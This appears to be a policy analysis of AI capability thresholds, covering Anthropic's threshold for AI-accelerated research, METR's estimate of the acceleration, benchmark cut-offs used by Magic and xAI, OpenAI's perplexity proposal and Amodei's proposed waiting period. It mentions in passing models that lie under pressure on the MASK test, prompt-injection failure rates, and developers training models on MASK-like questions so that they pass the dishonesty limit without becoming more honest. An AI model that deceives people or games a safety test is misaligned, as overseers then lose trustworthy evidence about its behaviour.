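Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also meet it through what it calls "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

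1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.
2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
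3. If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

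The factor of two is exact, but Anthropic leaves open much of what someone would need to know to apply it.

| Term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to use and how to combine them |
| Three model generations | Whether Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are one generation or two |
| Without "significant" AI contributions | When AI's contributions became significant |
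| "Substantially attributable" | Whether AI must cause a third of the acceleration or most of it |
| "Plausible" | Whether a 20 per cent chance is enough |
| "Expect" | How far ahead to look |

Anthropic could specify some of these details, but "substantially" and "plausible" are vague. The rate without AI is hard to measure because nobody can observe how quickly Anthropic would progress today if its researchers had no AI models.

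### Earlier wordings

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", according to the announcement as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. The July 2026 wording refers to capabilities instead of effective scaling.

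The result can depend on which measure is used. If a company's effective compute starts to grow twice as fast, but each further tenfold increase adds less to what its models can do, capabilities may improve only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's example of the 81-fold gain still uses effective compute, so even the July policy does not make clear which measure counts.

The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, described the threshold as a doubling of the rate of progress. Readers found the wording unclear, and on 2 April Anthropic published a clearer definition, saying it did not significantly change the substance. In August, Anthropic again listed an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous risk report.

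Anthropic made a larger change to what it commits to do when it crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

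Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the old promises. In a companion post, he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

If crossing the threshold changes little, the complaint that it separates nearly identical cases is much weaker. But outsiders also learn less from it about what Anthropic will do.

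### The evidence up to September 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

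METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the risk report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's case also depended heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

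Anthropic addressed partial acceleration in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had sped up progress in 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

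Anthropic's later estimates were higher. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated about 1.7 times.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw the test scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code changes and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use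 of their models.

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic maintains its own version, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI. When the scores of successive models are plotted against time, the slope shows how quickly capabilities are improving. METR found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

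Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on the index before October 2025 and have gained 19 points in the year since. The ratio is then 1.9, and a doubling would have required 20 points. The confidence interval corresponds to an annual gain of 15 to 28 points, so the scores are compatible with a pace well below or well above a doubling.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three of them, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone with access only to released models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

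METR also judged, from all its evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval does not cover every way the index could be misleading. For example, the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become.

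The policy also requires a plausible link between the acceleration and AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it considered this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did relatively little research by itself.

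Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the case for the 80 per cent figure.

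Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold technical details, but it applies less clearly to Anthropic's forecasts, because knowing how fast a rival expects to progress does not by itself show anyone how to match it. McCandlish also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy, and on 10 November Anthropic was still promising further reports.

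### A twelvefold gain in productivity and a doubled pace

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these figures measured the pace of progress, Anthropic would have passed its threshold long ago.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. People also seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

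Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean progress was 12 times as fast, because researchers' labour is only one of several inputs. The argument comes from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning can be combined with the example in Anthropic's policy:

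1. In a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain.
2. A doubled pace means an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three years of algorithmic progress in one.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments has not changed, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour.
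4. To triple the pace of algorithmic progress, labour must therefore become nine times as productive.

The same assumptions give the overall pace for other gains in productivity.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Pace of progress in algorithms | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

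A twelvefold gain would thus put Anthropic only slightly above its threshold. If staff overestimated their productivity by a factor of three, the true fourfold gain would leave the company well below it.

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in productivity must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates, with much uncertainty, that a doubled pace now requires about a tenfold gain. This is close to what the staff reported, but the agreement is only modest evidence for either figure. The estimate also simplifies by assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and a different balance would change the required gain considerably.

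Counts of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. By the reasoning above, a doubling of output would raise the overall pace by only about a fifth.

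### What Anthropic announced in November

Anthropic discussed the threshold in the investor prospectus for its planned public share sale. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

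On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

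By contrast, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's progress. A rate of progress is hard to attribute to one model. Suppose a company releases four models in a year, and each makes research about 20 per cent faster than the one before. After the fourth, research is about 2.07 times as fast as at the start, although no single model came close to doubling it. As with risk creep, the doubling is visible only in a comparison with a fixed baseline.

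Counting expected progress also lets a company apply safeguards before faster research shows up in test scores. If researchers began to work much faster in January, the first model to benefit might be ready in June, and it could take two more models before the scores showed a clear change in slope. A company that waited for those scores might apply its safeguards a year late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators.

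However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic had prevented it from discussing. The policy also gives no date by which the expected doubling must occur, so two companies that both expect AI to double the pace of progress within ten years could reasonably disagree about whether they have already met the threshold.

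### Different verdicts from the same data

METR also published a review of the August risk report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

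With a baseline of 10 index points a year, 1.97 times is 19.7 points, 0.3 short of a doubling. A measurement with an interval as wide as METR's could not reliably detect such a small difference. A company that applies safeguards unless it can show that it is below the threshold would have applied them in July, while one that waits for proof of a doubling would still not have applied them by November.

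The choice of baseline can matter more than this measurement uncertainty. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline for its overall judgement, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest rate of progress sustained over an extended period without significant AI contributions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress may therefore have been faster in part of METR's baseline period than in the rest.

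Suppose the index rose at 8 points a year in the first half of the baseline period and 12 in the second, for an average of 10. The current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the faster rate. If the faster half covered three model generations and AI had not yet contributed much, the policy requires the lower figure. Anthropic's belief that AI did not cause the speed-up in 2025 makes this reading more plausible. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

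The policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect today without AI. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, other factors account for 1.8 of the 9 extra points in the example. Without AI, the index would rise by 11.8 points a year, and the current 19 points is about 1.6 times that. On this reading, Anthropic would need to reach about 2.7 times its earlier pace before AI alone had doubled the pace. That figure is still just inside METR's confidence interval.

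| Reading | Pace, as a multiple of the comparison rate | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | No |
| Index including unreleased models | 1.9 | Not quite |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Borderline |
| Current pace compared with the estimated pace without AI | 1.6 | No |
| Anthropic's expectation on 10 November | Not published | Yes |

Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her view fits METR's overall judgement and its statement that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. But someone could accept METR's figures and still disagree with her if they used a faster baseline or insisted on the comparison with research done without AI.

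More data would narrow the confidence interval, but these disagreements would remain until Anthropic specified the comparison more fully. It could name the index, fix the baseline period and state how far ahead it should forecast. Anyone with the data could then calculate the same ratio, although Anthropic would still have to estimate what its researchers could achieve without AI.

### What crossing the threshold required

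The policy does not require Anthropic to stop development when it meets this threshold. It commits the company to a set of measures:

- **Security research.** Anthropic will fund ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers.
- **Internal monitoring.** It will record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.
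- **Alignment assessments.** It will examine its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- **Tests of safeguards.** Its own testers should become better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.
- **Risk reports.** It will publish its progress on these measures and submit the reports to at least one independent expert reviewer.

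Anthropic had begun some of this work before November and had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed its goal for testing safeguards on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties. But that goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, while the policy's measure refers to Anthropic's safeguards in general.

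The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The same should hold for malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet these standards itself, and whether it does may depend on what its competitors do.

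Whether the company or a model has crossed the threshold also affects when Anthropic must seek outside review. Elsewhere, the policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. That rule may not apply if the company has crossed it but no current model has. Anthropic still promises outside review at the threshold in its list of measures, so it would find it hard to justify going without one.

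Anthropic made a stronger commitment for when it is ahead of its competitors. If it has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would probably struggle to show that no competitor was close, because METR assessed only Anthropic and OpenAI reports strong progress towards its own automated researcher.

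On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

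## Test scores as limits, from benchmark cut-offs to perplexity

Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would advance without AI to apply its threshold for the pace of progress. A limit based on a named test's score doesn't require such an estimate. Magic and xAI relied on test scores more than most other developers. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry set shared limits using a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a mandatory waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.

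### The cut-offs of Magic and xAI

In its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy*, Magic, which develops coding models, set a cut-off of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming competition problems. If a model scored higher at the end of training, Magic would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, those tests would cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and possibly biological weapons.

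A programming score is very indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Magic used one to tell whether its models had caught up with the best public models, which then scored a little under 50 per cent. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers with weaker models, similarly reasons that a model below a "General Capability Threshold" is behind the frontier, so inexpensive tests are enough. This is reasonable if stronger models are already available and have proved safe. It is less convincing if those models have safeguards and the weaker one does not.

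The cut-off soon stopped distinguishing the most capable models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which scored about 66 per cent. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems over time, so a score of 50 per cent in 2024 is not equivalent to the same score in 2026.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, used scores to decide whether it could release a model. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated framework within three months. The version that xAI (2025) published in August set out "quantitative thresholds", two of which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and its LessWrong version quote. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 queries on restricted subjects. MASK has 1,000 questions that measure whether a model lies about its beliefs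 under pressure, as LLM Stats' *MASK* explains.

A limit of one half simply means that the model lies less often than not, but there is no obvious reason why a model that lies 49 per cent of the time should be safe to release. Choosing a better percentage would not answer a further objection from AI Lab Watch, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes a disaster.

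xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that apparently missed the MASK limit. The company explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result was not a serious concern. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* replies that the framework made no exception for a model's purpose. xAI may have had a point about how people would use the model, although a coding agent that works with little supervision is also a place where dishonesty could do harm. Either way, the company had turned a bright line into one consideration among several.

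In December 2025, xAI (2025) published a successor framework that sorted worrying behaviour into three groups: abuse potential, tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities such as cyberattack skills. xAI (2026) kept these groups in its June 2026 version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Test of Grok 4.20 (single-agent version) | Failure rate |
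|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | 0% |
| The same, with a user trying to bypass the safeguards | 1% |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks that the model carries out with tools | 30% |
| AgentDojo: attacks hidden in material the model reads | 33% |

A limit of 1 in 20 would pass this model easily on the chat tests. On AgentHarm, the model exceeds the same limit sixfold.

### How score thresholds fail

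Errors in a test can keep a model below a cut-off. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 problems have faulty answer keys that reject correct solutions. A model that can solve 54 per cent of the problems would get credit for only about 49, which is below a cut-off of 50. With corrected answer keys, the same model would be above it.

A model can also score well because it saw the problems in training. OpenAI suspected this when Astra got a perfect score on a test of publicly known software flaws. The effect depends on what a good score leads to. Under Magic's policy, memorised answers would bring extra safety tests forward, wasting some effort. Under xAI's policy, a developer could get a model below the dishonesty limit by training it on questions like those in MASK, without making it more honest elsewhere.

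Tests also become saturated, meaning the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them. A cut-off on a saturated test still separates strong models from weak ones, but developers cannot use the test to set a higher cut-off.

Finally, the same model can get very different scores in different set-ups. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported two scores for the model on a test made up of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the information the model keeps in view. If a law had set a limit of 80 per cent, Astra would have exceeded it only with the second harness.

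Both results are valid. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies, and it is better for that purpose because it tests all their models the same way. A tester trying to rule out a dangerous capability should use the best set-up available, since a capable attacker would. A law with a score limit would therefore have to specify the harness as well as the number, and be updated as developers found better harnesses.

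### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that he expects to remain useful for longer. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. If the model gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N, then:

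log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the log-perplexity is ln(100) ÷ 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the last two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, which would lower the log-perplexity to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

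OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores are for base models, which have completed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. The perplexities below assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

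| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Perplexity has several advantages as a basis for limits. OpenAI has tracked it for years, whereas the tests it used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. Unlike training compute, perplexity improves when researchers find a more efficient way to train a model. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can also track prediction error during training, so they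 could stop before a model crosses a limit.

A perplexity limit would apply whatever caused the progress, so it also avoids the dispute over causes that complicates Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with AI playing a smaller part. He fears that AI could bring an "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

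### Comparing laboratories

Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Mint's *Explained* notes. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. One company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, so the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.90 and the second 0.75. A limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company.

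When Microsoft published a score for its MAI-2 Base model, it avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text, with permission, and dividing it the same way OpenAI did. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other companies report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens. If the passage above is 400 bytes long, both models score about 0.32.

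Measuring in bits per byte still leaves the problem of choosing the text. A sample of OpenAI's code may favour a model trained on similar code. Pachocki acknowledges that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If companies agreed on a public text, it could end up in their training data, while a secret one would need a trusted organisation to hold it and run the tests.

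Even OpenAI's own series of scores may not be fully consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the test text is small. He suggests that each company start by publishing the scores of its own successive models, which would show whether its progress was speeding up even if the scores could not be compared with those of its rivals.

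### What perplexity misses

According to Mowshowitz, the perplexity scores of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI built reasoning models that could do far more than GPT-4. Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have distinguished GPT-4 from GPT-5.2.

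A developer that reached a perplexity limit could stop improving its base model and spend its money on reasoning and better tools instead. Its models could then become much more dangerous without crossing the limit. This gap is more serious than the difficulty of comparing companies.

Perplexity is also a proxy, and its relation to particular dangers is unknown until after the fact. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz adds that lower perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76, since many things were improving at once. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind have pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

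Equal drops in log-perplexity may not mean equal gains in ability, either. Even a perfect model could not predict all of a text, so log-perplexity has a minimum above zero, and nobody knows what it is. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.40, the same fall removes less than a quarter. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence. A limit set 0.02 too low could therefore matter a great deal, but developers cannot tell how much without knowing the minimum.

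### A limit without a number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea the same day, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

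On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal in a joint post for OpenAI. They want to limit how much more capable than people AI may become, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Perplexity would be used "alongside other evaluations", which could cover some of the gains from reasoning that perplexity misses. The condition for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models.

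Neither post gives a number for the first limit. Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants shared norms for testing models in that range to be in place by the time developers first use them, but he does not propose stopping there. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

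An exact limit would settle when a developer must stop, but someone would still have to decide when monitoring was good enough for the developer to continue. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will require some judgement. OpenAI could reduce the room for dispute by naming a test for monitors, such as catching 95 per cent of deliberately planted misbehaviour, but that score would have the weaknesses already described.

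### Amodei's proposals

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for the companies that build the most advanced models. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. He wants the legislation to follow five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

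- **Risk assessments.** Companies must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- **Tests and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent assessors get nearly the same access as employees.
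- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the period.
- **Capability thresholds.** Regulators can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a certain level without matching safety and security.

Like OpenAI, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power and gives no numerical values for them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would leave the levels to a qualified government agency. He differs from OpenAI mainly in wanting the thresholds set in law, because one company that ignored a voluntary standard could put the public at risk.

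Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments and tests but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He finds it hard to see how a law could specify a risk report difficult to game.

Anthropic is already trying two measures itself, which Amodei describes as experiments, not permanent commitments. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic may postpone the training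 further if it is not satisfied in January.

### What a waiting period can do

A score limit caps how capable a model may become. A required waiting period before one model can contribute to the next could slow development even if every capability test were unreliable. It also gives researchers time to study a new model, which they would need to set a sensible score limit.

The effect grows as AI speeds up research. For example, a developer might need a fixed number of days to build each model and be unable to start until it is allowed to use the previous one.

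| Days to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait allows only about four models a year, however fast the work becomes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so Anthropic's trial would do little to slow a company that takes months to build a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. It also reports that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The table overstates the effect of a wait, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

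But a waiting period does not limit how much each model improves on the last. Four large improvements in a year could make a developer's models too capable for people to monitor, and only a limit on capability would prevent that.

The proposed law would still have a threshold, because the wait applies only to models with "significantly" greater capabilities. A series of small improvements could avoid the wait through risk creep, unless regulators compared each model with the last one that had gone through it. Anthropic's own trial has a stricter trigger, since it covers any model that advances the frontier.

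Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt from the wait once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use. This creates borderline cases that the length of the wait cannot resolve. If the new model helps build a tool that finds errors in training data, the tool may make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides whether such work is exempt.

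According to the same article, outsiders probably could not check the six-week delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date. Anthropic told investors in October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. In the article's view, Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and see how staff use a new model during the wait if the company gave them access to its training schedules and usage records.

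Other critics want a ban rather than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid the question of how long to wait, but legislators would still have to define "too powerful", and developers would have to determine whether a model met that definition before they finished building it.

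## Whether a precise threshold must be arbitrary

A ban on AI that is "too powerful" would still require someone to decide where "too powerful" begins, and critics could call any exact answer arbitrary. They might mean that there is no good reason for a threshold, that there is no good reason to choose one number over its neighbours, or that the threshold treats nearly identical models very differently. Legal theorists can explain why laws need thresholds and why the choice between neighbouring numbers often matters little. Treating similar models unequally is harder to defend, but lawmakers can reduce the inequality by changing what happens at the threshold.

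### Whether to have a threshold

A developer either applies a particular safeguard to a model or doesn't, so any method of deciding divides models into two groups. *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) similarly approaches the sorites argument by looking at how people classify things instead of what their words mean.

Suppose a committee is deciding which models in a series need safeguards. The models raise novices' success rate by 0 to 80 percentage points, in steps of a tenth of a point. The committee requires safeguards at 80 but not at 0, and it always gives the same answer about the same model. There must then be two adjacent models that get different answers. The committee may believe that a tenth of a point never matters, but it cannot apply that belief to every pair of adjacent models.

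An inconsistent committee has no such boundary. It might require safeguards for a 6-point model on some days but not others, and the probability that it requires them then rises gradually along the series. Where that probability is one half, the committee would treat two identical models differently half the time. This is worse than the unequal treatment a fixed line causes, because the models do not differ at all.

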